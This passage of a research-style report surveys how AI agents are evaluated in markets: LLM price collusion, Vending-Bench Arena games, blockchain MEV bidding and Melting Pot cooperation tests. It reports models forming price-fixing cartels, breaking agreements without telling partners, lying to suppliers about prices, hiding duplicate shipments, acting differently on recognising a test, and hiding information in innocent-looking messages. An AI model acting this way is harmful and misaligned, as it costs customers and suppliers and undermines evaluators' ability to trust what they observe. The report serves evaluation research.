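If tacit collusion works, no agent cuts prices or retaliates, so price data can't show whether the threat of retaliation is keeping prices high. Fish and colleagues looked for evidence of this threat in the agents' written plans. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. About 60% of those 221 came from agents given the first prompt.

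An agent's written reasons may not be its real ones, so the researchers tested whether the plans affected prices. They reset the simulation to an earlier period, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its insights and let it choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, prices rose by an average of 0.04, in a market where the cost is 1 and the monopoly price about 1.93. With sentences about undercutting instead, prices fell by about 0.04. Erasing the insights can't by itself explain both results, so the content of the plan must have mattered.

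The evidence of retaliation is weaker. Fish and colleagues estimated how an agent's price depended on its own and its competitor's prices in the previous period. With the first prompt, when a competitor cut its price by 0.10, the agent's price was about 0.01 lower in the next period, and part of that reduction carried over into later periods. With the second prompt, the agent's price was about 0.002 lower. The researchers describe this pattern as consistent with reward and punishment.

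Taken at face value, however, even the stronger response would be too weak to deter a price cut. Suppose a seller lowered its price from the monopoly level of 1.93 to 1.66 and kept it there. By this estimate, its competitor's price would end up only about 0.05 lower, and the first seller would still earn more than before. The estimate comes from price changes the agents chose, many of them probably small, so the agents might respond more strongly to a large cut. The experiment shows that worry about price wars raises prices, but not that the worry is justified.

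### Markets that mix models

In a real market, competing shops may buy pricing software built on different models. Lee simulated markets with four sellers, using the cheapest current models from four companies: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash, all with reasoning off or at its minimum. Some markets used one model for all four sellers, some used two models for two sellers each, and some used all four models. Lee ran each combination 20 times for 200 periods, and the results below come from the last 50 periods of each run. The consumer score is 0 at the monopoly price and 1 at the competitive price.

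| Sellers | Collusion index | Average price | Runs that settled | Consumer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 | 0.21 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 | −0.19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 | 0.76 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 | −0.11 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 | −0.01 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 | 0.32 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 | 0.94 |

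The GPT markets have the lowest collusion index and the highest prices. In 14 of their 20 runs, prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, which is more than a monopolist would charge. The agents' plans contained no profit calculations, only a rule to price close to the other sellers, so prices followed whichever seller had changed its price last. An evaluator who looked only at profits would have called these markets competitive.

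Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00, and in four runs the market settled at that price, far above the monopoly level. The sellers in those runs each earned less than half the competitive profit, while their notes described a stable cooperative equilibrium. Counting words like "collude" is a poor way to detect collusion. DeepSeek sellers used such words more often than sellers running any other model, but half of their markets ended near the competitive price.

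Gemini's high opening price also affected the other sellers in its market. Prices in most markets fell for about 30 periods and then stopped changing, and they settled at a higher level if Gemini was present. When two Gemini sellers replaced two of the four DeepSeek sellers, the index rose from 0.24 to 0.73. The remaining DeepSeek sellers benefited more than the Gemini sellers, with an index of 0.87 against 0.59, because they charged slightly less (1.79 on average, against 1.85). An investigator looking for the company that profited most would therefore find a DeepSeek seller, which had stayed just below Gemini's price as it fell and whose software hadn't raised prices.

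Lee compared each mixed market with the average of the single-model markets for the same models. Some of the seven estimated effects are positive and others negative, and none is statistically significant under Lee's main test after correcting for multiple comparisons. The drop in the market with one of each model is the best supported, because it was nearly the same in two separate batches of runs and was significant under a second test after the same correction. Lee tested only small models with little or no reasoning, so the ranking of companies is not a ranking of their best models.

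### Collusion in double auctions

The sellers in these experiments could communicate only through their prices. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes a market where sellers could also send messages. In each of eight rounds of a double auction, three buyers submitted bids and three sellers submitted asks. When the market matched a bid with an ask, the trade price was their midpoint. The prompt told each agent to maximize its cumulative profit and explained how to send messages, but did not suggest what to use them for.

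Sellers used the messages to propose minimum prices and to take turns making the best trade. Another language model, o3, read the records and scored each agent from 0 to 10 for illegality. Grok 4 scored at least 7 in 75% of its games, DeepSeek R1 in 71%, Claude Opus 4 in 36% and GPT-4o in 23%.

The scores describe what agents wrote, and the experiment has no collusion index to show how far prices moved. An agent that proposes a price floor that no one follows has tried to collude, but customers may have lost nothing. o3 was also one of the 13 models tested.

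In some games the researchers stopped sellers from messaging each other, and some sellers made arrangements with buyers instead. In one case a seller asked 40 and a buyer bid 64, which set their price at 52 and made it likely that the market would match them. They repeated this six times. The judge gave the arrangement 9 out of 10, but it differs from a seller cartel because the buyer agreed to the price and the likely losers were other traders who missed out on a match.

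### Vending-Bench Arena in 2026

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, has produced the longest record of cartels among language models. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a single agent starts with $500 and a simulated vending machine. It has a year to find suppliers, negotiate by email, set prices and deal with complaints, and its score is its final bank balance. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, but each has its own score.

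*Andon Labs*, a reference page on the company's work, quotes an arena prompt that put the agents under pressure by threatening to shut down the less profitable ones. Nobody has published the competitive and monopoly profits for this market, so there is no collusion index. The evidence comes from the agents' emails, notes and prices.

Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel in the arena in February 2026. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels but did so less than earlier models.

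Claude Fable 5 reversed the trend in June. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers five arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5 never did. In one run, Fable 5 first ruled out price-fixing as unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later considered proposing it as "market stabilization". Fable 5 still finished behind both other models.

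In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap that large would still appear by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to propose coordination. After adjusting for the number of emails, its rate of emails about coordination was still more than double that of Opus 4.8.

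In the July arena games, Claude Opus 5 competed against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. After the others agreed, Sol charged $2.14, according to TechCrunch, which Reece (2026) quotes. The cut reduced Sol's margin from 65 cents to 64 and made it the cheapest seller. Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, adds that Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the $2.14 price, Sol complained to the simulated management and asked it to penalize Opus 5.

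Opus 5 went on to break the most agreements, with 11 to Sol's two and Kimi K3's one, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site that also cites TechCrunch. Opus 5 abandoned one deal with Kimi K3 and didn't tell it for a week. Customers gain when a cartel member cheats, so the agent that breaks the most agreements may also do the most to keep prices down. An evaluator measuring honesty should therefore count these episodes differently from one measuring harm to customers.

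Press reports often confuse solo scores with competition scores. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) both presented $11,182 as Opus 5's winning profit in the July competition. That figure is its average when playing alone, with no rivals to collude with or undercut. The $8,000 that Futurism gave for Opus 4.6 is also a solo score.

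Three newer models behaved differently in September. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes four arena games between them in which none colluded. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, whereas Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games. Their average final balances were:

| Model | Playing alone | In the arena |
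|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

All three still deceived their suppliers, which a check for price-fixing alone would have missed. Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous one had charged those amounts. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had billed it for, and Grok 4.7 recorded in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the agent could see the true figure or its reasoning showed that it had invented the number.

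It's hard to know how far to trust that good behavior. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item from November, relays Andon Labs' report that Claude Fable 5.2 recognized the single-player test and recalled details from the paper about it. The model treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap, placed only small orders and came twelfth. An agent this suspicious might also avoid collusion because it thinks someone is watching. Awareness of the test seems to have had the opposite effect on Fable 5, which sometimes excused its conduct on the grounds that the customers weren't real.

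### Telling collusion from poor learning

Fish and colleagues define algorithmic collusion broadly, as any above-competitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without people designing them to. This includes cases where sellers have failed to learn. The distinction may not matter to a customer, but a regulator needs to know whether sellers are colluding or have failed to learn, because better training could fix a failure to learn but might make real collusion worse.

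Regret, the extra profit a seller could have earned with a different strategy, distinguishes collusion from poor learning. If sellers are colluding, a seller that cuts its price should lose in the long run because its rivals will retaliate. If sellers have learned badly, a price cut would increase a seller's profit, but they haven't discovered this.

The most direct test is to force a price cut. The evaluator stops training, makes one seller charge less for a period and then lets it choose freely again. The evaluator then compares that seller's total profit over the following periods with its profit in a copy of the simulation without the cut. If rivals retaliate long enough to cancel the gain and then return to the high price, as Calvano and colleagues saw, that is good evidence of collusion. If rivals do nothing and the cut raises the seller's profit, the price was high for some other reason.

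A seller that cuts its price after a rival does isn't always retaliating. Suppose one of two sellers drops from 1.93 to 1.47, the competitive price, and stays there. The other seller's most profitable reply for that period is also 1.47, so it would cut its price even if it had no intention of punishing its rival. A reply of 1.30 looks much more like punishment, because it would cost the seller about a seventh of its profit for the period and cost its rival about a third.

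Lee recorded how sellers reacted when a rival first undercut them, but did not force any cuts. After period 30, Gemini sellers responded by lowering their price in the next period only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers 18%. These models had the most profitable markets, and their prices seem to have stayed high mainly because the sellers had stopped adjusting them. But Lee counted any undercut of a cent or more, and it may be sensible for a seller to ignore a one-cent difference. The resets that Fish and colleagues used to change agents' plans would make it easy to test a bigger cut.

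Replacing a partner can help distinguish learned coordination from a fixed high price. If two sellers have learned to coordinate with each other, a newcomer that doesn't know their habits should disrupt the arrangement. If one of them starts with a high price and keeps it there regardless of its opponent, the newcomer can keep undercutting it, much as DeepSeek did to Gemini. The arena's September games can't show whether Grok 4.7 would turn down a cartel, since a model that never proposes one may still accept, as Opus 4.8 did. Putting Grok 4.7 in a game with Fable 5 would help answer this.

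Removing the message channel shows whether collusion depends on communication. If prices fall to the competitive level without messages, the agents needed to communicate to collude. If prices stay high, as they did with Fish and colleagues' sellers, which could not communicate, either tacit collusion or poor learning could explain it, and the evaluator still has to force a price cut to tell which. Removing the channel is safer than searching the messages for incriminating ones. The CMA cites research in which agents instructed not to share sensitive information learned to hide it in an innocent-looking message about the weather.

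Adding sellers should make collusion harder to sustain, because each seller gains more by undercutting the others. In Lee's market, the best possible cut from the monopoly price raises a seller's profit for the period by about 22% with two sellers and about 77% with four. The evaluator has to recalculate the competitive and monopoly prices whenever the number of sellers changes. Going from two sellers to four lowers the competitive price from 1.47 to 1.33 and raises the monopoly price from 1.93 to 2.05. If the index falls when sellers are added, that is only weak evidence that the sellers were colluding before, since even a slow learner is more likely to notice a gain of 77% than one of 22%. The CMA cites work by Keppo and colleagues, who found that using more agents, and more varied ones, reduced the risk of collusion. Lee's results agree only in part, because four copies of Claude still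 reached an index of 0.79, and mixing two models sometimes raised the index.

Sceptics think that much of what the literature calls collusion is poor learning. A Q-learning seller has to try undercutting often enough to learn that it is profitable, but most of these programs experiment less as training goes on. If they stop too early, a seller can get stuck at a high price even without a threat of retaliation to keep it there. Lee cites Abada and Lambin (2023) and den Boer and colleagues (2022) for this argument. Asker and colleagues (2024) found that prices depended on whether sellers could learn only what their actual price earned or also what other prices would have earned. This suggests also checking whether prices fall when sellers get that extra information or more time to experiment.

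For Q-learning, the forced price cut is the best evidence against the sceptics' explanation, because sellers that had merely stopped exploring would have no reason to punish a rival and then return to the old price together. It doesn't settle the matter for every later study, since many used other algorithms. The objection about long training doesn't apply to language models, which reach high prices within a few dozen periods, but they can fail in their own ways. Gemini sellers that opened at 3.00 and settled on that same price earned less than half the competitive profit and had learned very little. The sceptics' explanation fits that case well, and it may also fit other language-model results described as collusion. None of the pricing experiments with language models described here forced a price cut.

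Assad and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence from outside the laboratory. They studied German petrol stations and found that in places with two competing stations, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software but not when only one had. This suggests that the rise came from how the two programs interacted, because software that simply set prices too high should have had an effect even when only one station used it. But researchers can't reset a town's petrol stations and make one cut its price to see how the other responds, so they can't rule out that both programs had learned badly in the same way.

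## Blockchains as test environments with real money

Researchers can copy the state of a blockchain market and run it again, which they can't do with a town's petrol stations. Programs compete in these markets for real money, completed trades are public, and anyone can enter their own program.

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep in identical copies, with no central operator. Users broadcast the transactions they want to make, and these usually wait in a public pool. At short intervals one participant, the block producer, chooses some of them, puts them in order and adds them to the record as a block. Some blockchains, such as Ethereum, also run smart contracts, which are small programs whose correct execution every participant can verify (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019, *Flash Boys 2.0*). A smart contract can hold money and pay it out under conditions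 written in its code.

Many smart contracts are exchanges. In one common design, the contract holds reserves of two currencies and swaps one for the other at a price that rises with each purchase, so the price a trader pays depends on earlier trades. Suppose a user is about to buy a token at $10.00. Someone who sees the pending order can buy first and push the price to $10.20. The user then buys at $10.20 and pushes the price to $10.50, and the first trader sells. This is a sandwich attack, and it costs the user 20 cents per token.

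Maximal extractable value (MEV) is the profit available to whoever controls which transactions go into a block and in what order. The M originally stood for "miner", the old name for Ethereum's block producers. Researchers broadened the term to include value that other parties extract, as *Extracting Godl [sic] from the Salt Mines* (2022) notes. Some MEV comes from arbitrage, which does less obvious harm. If one exchange sells a token for 1,000 and another will buy it for 1,100, a trader can buy and sell in one transaction and keep 100. If either half fails, the whole transaction fails, so the trader risks only the fee.

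### How searchers bid for position

Several searchers, the programs that look for these opportunities, often find the same one. Only the first to trade gets the 100, because that trade closes the price gap. Searchers therefore offer the block producer a fee for an earlier position.

Suppose two searchers see the opportunity and can see each other's bids. If one offers 10, the other gains by offering 11, and so on until the price of first place is about 99. The winner keeps 1 and the block producer gets the rest. Sealed bids lead to much the same result. If bids must be whole numbers and a coin toss breaks ties, both searchers bidding 99 is an equilibrium, and each earns 0.5 on average.

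If both bid 10 instead, each would earn 45 on average. But either could then bid 11 and earn 89 for certain, so the searchers face a social dilemma. Bidding low together would be collusion, however, because their entire gain would come from the block producer. The bids affect how the 100 is divided but not its size, so the contest reduces total welfare only to the extent that it wastes resources, for example on failed transactions and faster connections.

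Daian and colleagues recorded a real contest between two bots in November 2018, after somebody mistakenly offered to buy a token at ten times its market price. The bots placed a total of 85 bids in about 13 seconds. The block producer used bids from about five seconds in, so the winner earned roughly $267 and paid a fee of only $5. The loser paid about $1.50 for its failed transaction. If the block producer had used the winner's final bid, the fee would have been more than the trade was worth. Bidding that high can still be rational because the losing bidder also has to pay a fee.

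Over nine months of recordings, the bots' typical raises converged on 12.5%, the smallest that common Ethereum software would pass on. Daian and colleagues see this as a move towards cooperation at the block producers' expense. They prove that two bots can sustain an equilibrium in which they take turns making minimum raises, and each punishes a larger or early raise by bidding away all the profit. But a bot designed only to outbid its rival as cheaply as possible would also make minimum raises. To tell the difference, an evaluator could enter one unusually large raise, like a forced price cut, and see whether the rival tops it slightly or punishes it by bidding away the profit.

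### How Ethereum came to auction its blocks

Open bidding filled the network with repeated bids. The company Flashbots offered an alternative, which *Time to Bribe* (2023) describes as a sealed first-price auction. Searchers send their bids through a private channel instead of the public pool and pay nothing if they lose. They also can't see when a rival raises its bid in time to punish it, which removes the threat of retaliation that could have kept bids low.

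Ethereum later divided the block producer's job between builders and proposers. Builders collect transactions and searchers' bids, assemble them into blocks and bid to have their block chosen. The proposer, whose turn it is to add a block, normally takes the highest bid. Relays pass blocks from builders to the proposer but hide the contents until the proposer commits to a block, so that the proposer can't copy the builder's profitable trades.

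Ethereum's next upgrade, Glamsterdam, will build this separation into the protocol, according to *Glamsterdam Enshrines Proposer-Builder Separation* (Chowdhary, 2026). Developers plan to activate the upgrade on a test network on December 15 but have not set a date for the main network (EconoTimes, *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation*, 2026).

### The case for testing cooperative AI here

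*Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) proposes blockchains as a testing ground for cooperative AI. Much of that field's research assumes that agents can bind themselves, inspect one another or rely on an honest mediator. On a blockchain, agents can make binding commitments through smart contracts, but their opponents are strangers who can profit from any weakness. One opponent can also use many addresses, so an agent may not know whether it has met that opponent before. Sun and colleagues offer an argument and examples but no experiment, and several of them work for Flashbots or the Ethereum Foundation.

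A smart contract can solve the prisoner's dilemma from the start of this report by requiring each agent to deposit 3 points, which it loses if it defects. Against a cooperator, defecting now yields 5 − 3 = 2 points, while cooperating yields 3. Against a defector, defecting yields 1 − 3 = −2, while cooperating yields 0. Each agent does better by cooperating whatever the other does, so neither has to trust the other.

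This works only if the contract can detect who defected. It can if the agents' moves are payments on the same blockchain. But if an agent was supposed to deliver a parcel, someone has to report whether it arrived, and that person may lie. Sun and colleagues warn that people may even misreport their preferences to their own agents if doing so gets them a better result.

A mediator can also exploit what it sees. Block producers act as mediators because they turn users' requests into binding transactions. They can test the effect of each request and insert their own trade just before or after it. Similarly, an auctioneer in a second-price auction who sees bids of 100 and 60 can add a false bid of 99, so that the winner pays 99 instead of 60.

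Sun and colleagues also describe two cars at a junction whose drivers follow a randomized traffic light. If both obey, each gets an average payoff of 4.3. A driver who goes fast while the other stops gets 7, and the one who stops gets 2. A driver who bribes the operator to let it go every time gains about 2.7 per crossing, which it can share with the operator. The victim can't prove cheating from one crossing, because an honest light would produce the same signal a third of the time. But a long run of identical signals would look suspicious, so the operator would do better to cheat only occasionally.

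In this game, deposits can discourage a driver from disobeying the light, but they don't help if the operator has been bribed. The light sometimes tells one driver to stop and the other to proceed with caution. The second driver would gain 1 by going fast instead, so a deposit of more than 1 would remove the temptation.

Some methods for getting learning agents to cooperate require each agent to know the others' parameters, the numbers that determine how they behave and learn. Companies may refuse to reveal these for commercial reasons. They could have a trusted mediator certify the parameters, but the mediator could take bribes to certify false ones. An agent could instead estimate its opponents' parameters from their behavior, but Sun and colleagues expect this to work less well.

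Cryptography offers a partial solution, because it can prove that a particular model produced an output without revealing the model. In 2023, Sun and colleagues reported that this takes 10 to 20 times the normal computation for a model the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Proving that an agent ran a certain model doesn't show that the model will behave well. Xia, Li and colleagues note in *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) that people can formally verify a simple rule-based bot against its specification, but current proof systems can't do this for a language model with 13 billion parameters.

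Watching for cheating and punishing it afterwards takes fewer resources, but it fails if one act of cheating earns more than the penalty takes away. Sun and colleagues cite an April 2023 incident at an Ethereum relay that caused a $20 million loss.

A smart contract is only as binding as the blockchain that runs it. Daian and colleagues showed that enough MEV could make it profitable for block producers to rewrite past blocks. Zhang and Tian (2022), in *On Blockchain We Cooperate*, model agreement among block producers as a game in which they copy strategies that have earned high rewards. Depending on the rewards and penalties, the producers can all end up honest, all end up cheating, or split between the two. An evaluator who uses a blockchain to enforce agreements therefore relies on a second group of agents, the block producers, to keep cooperating.

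### A learned bidder on Polygon

Seoev, Gremyachikh and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to bid for arbitrage opportunities on Polygon, a network connected to Ethereum. When a user's transaction creates a price gap, searchers have about a quarter of a second to bid for the position immediately after that transaction in a sealed first-price auction.

The data covered 223,356 opportunities between December 2024 and September 2025. The researchers linked related addresses and found only 17 distinct searchers, with five to eight usually active in a week. They trained the agent with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, on the first half of the period and tested it on the second. For each opportunity, the agent chose what fraction of the value to bid. One version saw only the current opportunity, while another also saw five of the last ten auctions.

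The researchers first added the agent to the market as an extra bidder, then ran a second test in which it replaced the most successful searcher. They compared its profit with the most it could have earned by bidding just above the best rival bid each time. Profits are in MATIC, Polygon's currency.

| Test | Bidder | Auctions won | Share of possible profit | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra bidder | Agent without history | 39.9% | 44.9% | 99,341 |
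| Extra bidder | Agent with history | 35.2% | 48.8% | 107,881 |
| Leader's place | Actual leader | 53.9% | 56.5% | 33,998 |
| Leader's place | Agent without history | 58.5% | 75.0% | 45,070 |
| Leader's place | Agent with history | 44.7% | 80.9% | 48,660 |

The agent with history won fewer auctions than the one without but earned more, because it paid less when it won. When it took the leader's place, it earned 43% more than the leader had. The comparison includes no simple bidder that always offers a fixed fraction, such as 80%, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from learning.

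The second test also depends on a guess about missing data. The blockchain records only winning bids, so the runner-up's bid is unknown when the leader won. Seoev and colleagues assumed that it was just below the leader's. Suppose the leader bid 80 for an opportunity worth 100 and the runner-up bid 50. A bid of 60 would still have beaten the runner-up and earned 40, but the test would count it as a loss.

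Under this assumption, nobody could have earned more than the leader did in the auctions it won. All of the agent's extra profit must therefore have come from auctions the leader entered and lost. The result is evidence that the leader missed profitable opportunities, but it can't show whether the leader overpaid when it won.

### Arbitrage between blockchains

*When AI Agents Meet MEV* (Ye, Xu and Wu, 2026) reports that AI agents had made more than 140 million payments on blockchains by early 2026, worth $43 million in total. The average payment was about 31 cents, so most of this activity has little to do with contests over large trades. Ye and colleagues studied whether agents could profit by buying a currency on one blockchain and selling it on another. Their agents follow fixed rules and don't use a language model.

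The data covers 23,000 trades between ether and a dollar-backed token on Ethereum and two cheaper networks, Arbitrum and Base. Average prices in ten-second windows differed between Ethereum and Arbitrum by an average of 0.044%, though this figure comes from only 112 windows within 28 minutes. Prices on Arbitrum and Base differed by 0.013% across 954 windows on five days.

On a $10,000 trade between Arbitrum and Base, the average price gap is worth $1.30. Ye and colleagues put the cost of the trade at $0.70 by the cheapest route and found that the gap exceeded this cost in 63% of windows. Between Ethereum and Arbitrum, the same trade would bring in $4.40 on average but cost $5.25, so an agent would need to trade much more at a time to profit from the average gap.

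These estimates are probably too optimistic. The cost model includes network and transfer fees but has no separate term for the exchanges' own fees, which were at least 0.01% per trade in the sampled markets. Buying and selling $10,000 would cost another $2 at that rate, more than the average gap between Arbitrum and Base. The calculation also leaves out how a large trade moves the price against the trader.

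The researchers then simulated 180 days of trading over 12 routes between four blockchains. Their adaptive agent starts by estimating that each route has a 50% chance of success. After each attempt, it moves its estimate for that route a tenth of the way towards 100% if the attempt succeeded, or towards 0% if it failed. It usually picks the route with the highest expected profit but tries a random one 10% of the time.

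Over 100 runs, the adaptive agent earned an average of $2,627, while an agent that chose routes at random lost $135. The adaptive agent beat a greedy agent, which chose the route with the best estimated profit each day, in 57 runs, too close to an even split to show that it was better. It beat a simpler learning agent in 69 runs, which is stronger evidence. But each route's chance of success stayed fixed throughout a run, as the adaptive agent's learning rule assumes, whereas in a real market other searchers would crowd into the best routes.

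In another experiment, a simulated attacker looked at an agent's last 20 trades and predicted the time and route of the next one. The attacker was always right about a fully predictable agent. When the agent's randomness was set to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the attacker was right 54% of the time, and at 0.8 it was right 16% of the time. More randomness also reduced the agent's trading profit. Ye and colleagues recommend a moderate amount, but their attacker used simple rules of thumb, and an attacker that learned might still find a pattern. An agent in a mixed-motive market has to be predictable enough for partners to rely on its promises without letting opponents anticipate its trades.

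### Replay, simulation and live trading

Replaying historical data takes few resources and gives every agent exactly the same opportunities. The main weakness is that opponents don't react, so an agent can narrowly outbid a rival thousands of times without the rival ever raising its bid. Seoev and colleagues acknowledge this, and their data suggest that real searchers do adapt. One professional searcher bid a larger fraction of the value from its newer addresses than from its older ones. The agent captured 49% of possible profit as an extra bidder, but this result is therefore better evidence of its earnings in its first days in the market than of its long-run income. The researchers also left out opportunities that the agent would have missed because its messages arrived too late.

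In a simulation on a copy of the blockchain, the agent's actions affect what happens next. The evaluator copies the balances and smart contracts from a certain block and runs new transactions on them. The contracts respond exactly as the real ones would, which makes the simulation good for finding coding errors or measuring what a sandwich attack would cost a user. But the copy doesn't include the people and programs that were using the market. The evaluator has to supply substitutes, and the results depend on how well these imitate the real participants. Ye and colleagues' trading simulation is further removed from the market, because it generates price gaps from a statistical distribution instead of running the contracts.

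Neither method can recover private order flow, the transactions and bids that users and searchers send directly to builders. When bidding was open, Daian and colleagues could record losing bids by running their own computers on the network, but sealed auctions now prevent this. A simulation that includes only the public pool may therefore show an agent facing no competition for an opportunity that five rivals had also seen.

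Live trading includes these hidden rivals and their reactions. But each opportunity happens only once, so the evaluator can't see what a different bid would have earned. The evaluator can instead randomly assign each opportunity to one of two bidding strategies and compare their average profits. This works less well if rivals respond to one strategy by changing how they bid against both.

A live test can also change the market it measures. Daian and colleagues ran an arbitrage bot in 2017. It captured 58% of the opportunities it tried for, and they estimated that such a bot could make about $2,500 a day. Other bots outcompeted theirs soon after they published their findings, and most of the bots that were profitable in 2019 had entered the market shortly after publication. The researchers also released a tool for reducing fees, which bots came to need to compete in that market.

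Rule changes can make results from any of the three methods out of date. In July 2025, Base replaced a single two-second auction for position with ten auctions of a fifth of a second each. Anchuri, Felten and Mamageishvili (2026), in *Priority Gas Auction Cadence and Searcher Competition*, compared 3,032 searchers with 8,053 equally active addresses that did not compete for position. Relative to that group, searchers' fees fell by 59% between June and August. An agent trained on June's auctions would probably have overpaid in August. The exact size of the fall is uncertain because the comparison group paid almost nothing to begin with. If something else had cut all fees by the same percentage, that group's fees would have fallen by only a tiny amount.

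A shorter auction can lower fees even if searchers haven't learned restraint. Prices have less time to drift apart, so there is less to win, and fewer rivals can submit a bid in time. An evaluator should therefore compare bids with the value of the opportunity before drawing conclusions about competition. Arrival time can also decide who wins. Anchuri and colleagues estimate that a higher bid lost to a lower one that arrived earlier in at most 2.7% of contested opportunities, weighted by value. In September 2026, Arbitrum voted to adopt a similar auction whose length its governing body can adjust.

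Live tests can also cost other people money. Daian and colleagues found public messages from users begging a bot's owner to return what they had lost through typing errors. One user claimed to be a single parent, and another said they needed the money for their education. Nobody can verify these stories, but the bot's profits did come from someone. An evaluator could limit the damage by forbidding sandwich attacks and allowing only arbitrage. Seoev and colleagues argue that arbitrage corrects prices without harming the user whose transaction created the price gap, but Anchuri and colleagues point out that ordinary users still pay for searchers' fees through worse prices. None of these users agreed to take part in an experiment, and scoring the agent only on profit would count their losses as success.

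## Testing agents with partners they have not met

Programs that trade on a blockchain deal with unfamiliar parties from the start, but most learning agents don't. Developers usually train a group of agents together, and the agents adapt to each other's habits as well as to the task. If the developers then test the same group, a high score may reflect only how well the agents have adapted to each other.

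*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes Clean Up, a standard test environment in which seven agents live beside a river and an orchard. Each agent earns a point for every apple it picks. The river slowly fills with pollution, and apples stop growing if pollution reaches 40%. Suppose two agents learn to clean the river and the other five learn to pick apples. The group does well, but if the five pickers are then placed with two new agents that also leave the cleaning to others, the apples run out.

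*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) reports a case from an environment based on chemical reactions. Agents trained with the OPRE method did well with their training partners but badly when every player was a copy of the same agent. Some agents had specialized in part of the work and relied on others to do the rest. To find such weaknesses, an evaluator needs held-out partners, which the agents never met in training.

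### The Melting Pot protocol

Google DeepMind's Melting Pot suite tests agents with partners they did not meet in training. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes an expanded version with more than 50 environments and more than 250 test scenarios.

A test starts with a substrate, which is the physical environment and its rules, such as the map, the position of apples and how fast they grow back. Developers can train their agents on the substrate for as long as they like and by almost any method. They then submit the trained agents, called the focal population. The evaluator mixes some of these agents with a background population that the developers have never seen, and runs many episodes without further training. The score is the average reward of the focal agents. Because these agents already know the substrate, a poor score mostly reflects difficulty with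 unfamiliar partners.

In resident mode, the focal agents outnumber the strangers. This tests whether the focal agents' way of cooperating still works when a few newcomers join, who may be free riders. In visitor mode, the strangers outnumber the focal agents, which tests whether a focal agent can work out the strangers' customs and fit in. For example, a focal agent may visit one population that plants red berries and another that plants green ones. An agent that always plants red will fit in with the first population but not the second.

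Developers don't know in advance how many of their agents will take part, and the number can greatly affect the outcome. An agent that only picks apples does little harm if the other six agents clean the river, but seven such agents will starve. Willis and colleagues found a similar effect in Commons Harvest, where apples grow back only if some are left in the patch. In all five of their training runs, groups of two to four agents kept the orchard alive. Groups of five to seven quickly ate all the apples.

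The background agents, or bots, are also trained programs. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Melting Pot Contest* how designers make them. A designer decides how a bot should behave, trains it with rewards for that behavior, and often combines several learned behaviors with a short script. One such bot cleans the river only when others are cleaning. The designer then watches each bot for 10 to 30 episodes and rejects it if it doesn't behave as intended.

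### Checking that a scenario is a social dilemma

A scenario isn't a good test of cooperation if selfish agents have no reason to defect in it. A payoff table can show whether they have one when there are two agents with two actions each, but not when seven agents are moving around a map. Researchers therefore use a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. It has one line for the payoff from cooperating and another for the payoff from defecting, both plotted against the number of other agents that cooperate.

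Suppose five agents each decide whether to clean a river. If nobody cleans, each agent gets 4 apples. Every cleaner adds 3 apples to each agent's harvest, including its own, but loses 5 because of the time it spends cleaning. The two lines of the diagram are then:

| Other agents who clean | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from cleaning | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| Payoff from not cleaning | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 |

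An agent gains 2 apples by not cleaning, whatever the others do. But each agent gets 14 if all five clean and only 4 if none do, which makes this a social dilemma. One cleaner alone gets 2, while two cleaners get 5 each, more than the 4 they would get if nobody cleaned. Two is therefore the smallest number of agents who gain by cleaning together, which *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) calls the minimum viable coalition size. Dilemmas that need a larger coalition generally take more coordination to resolve.

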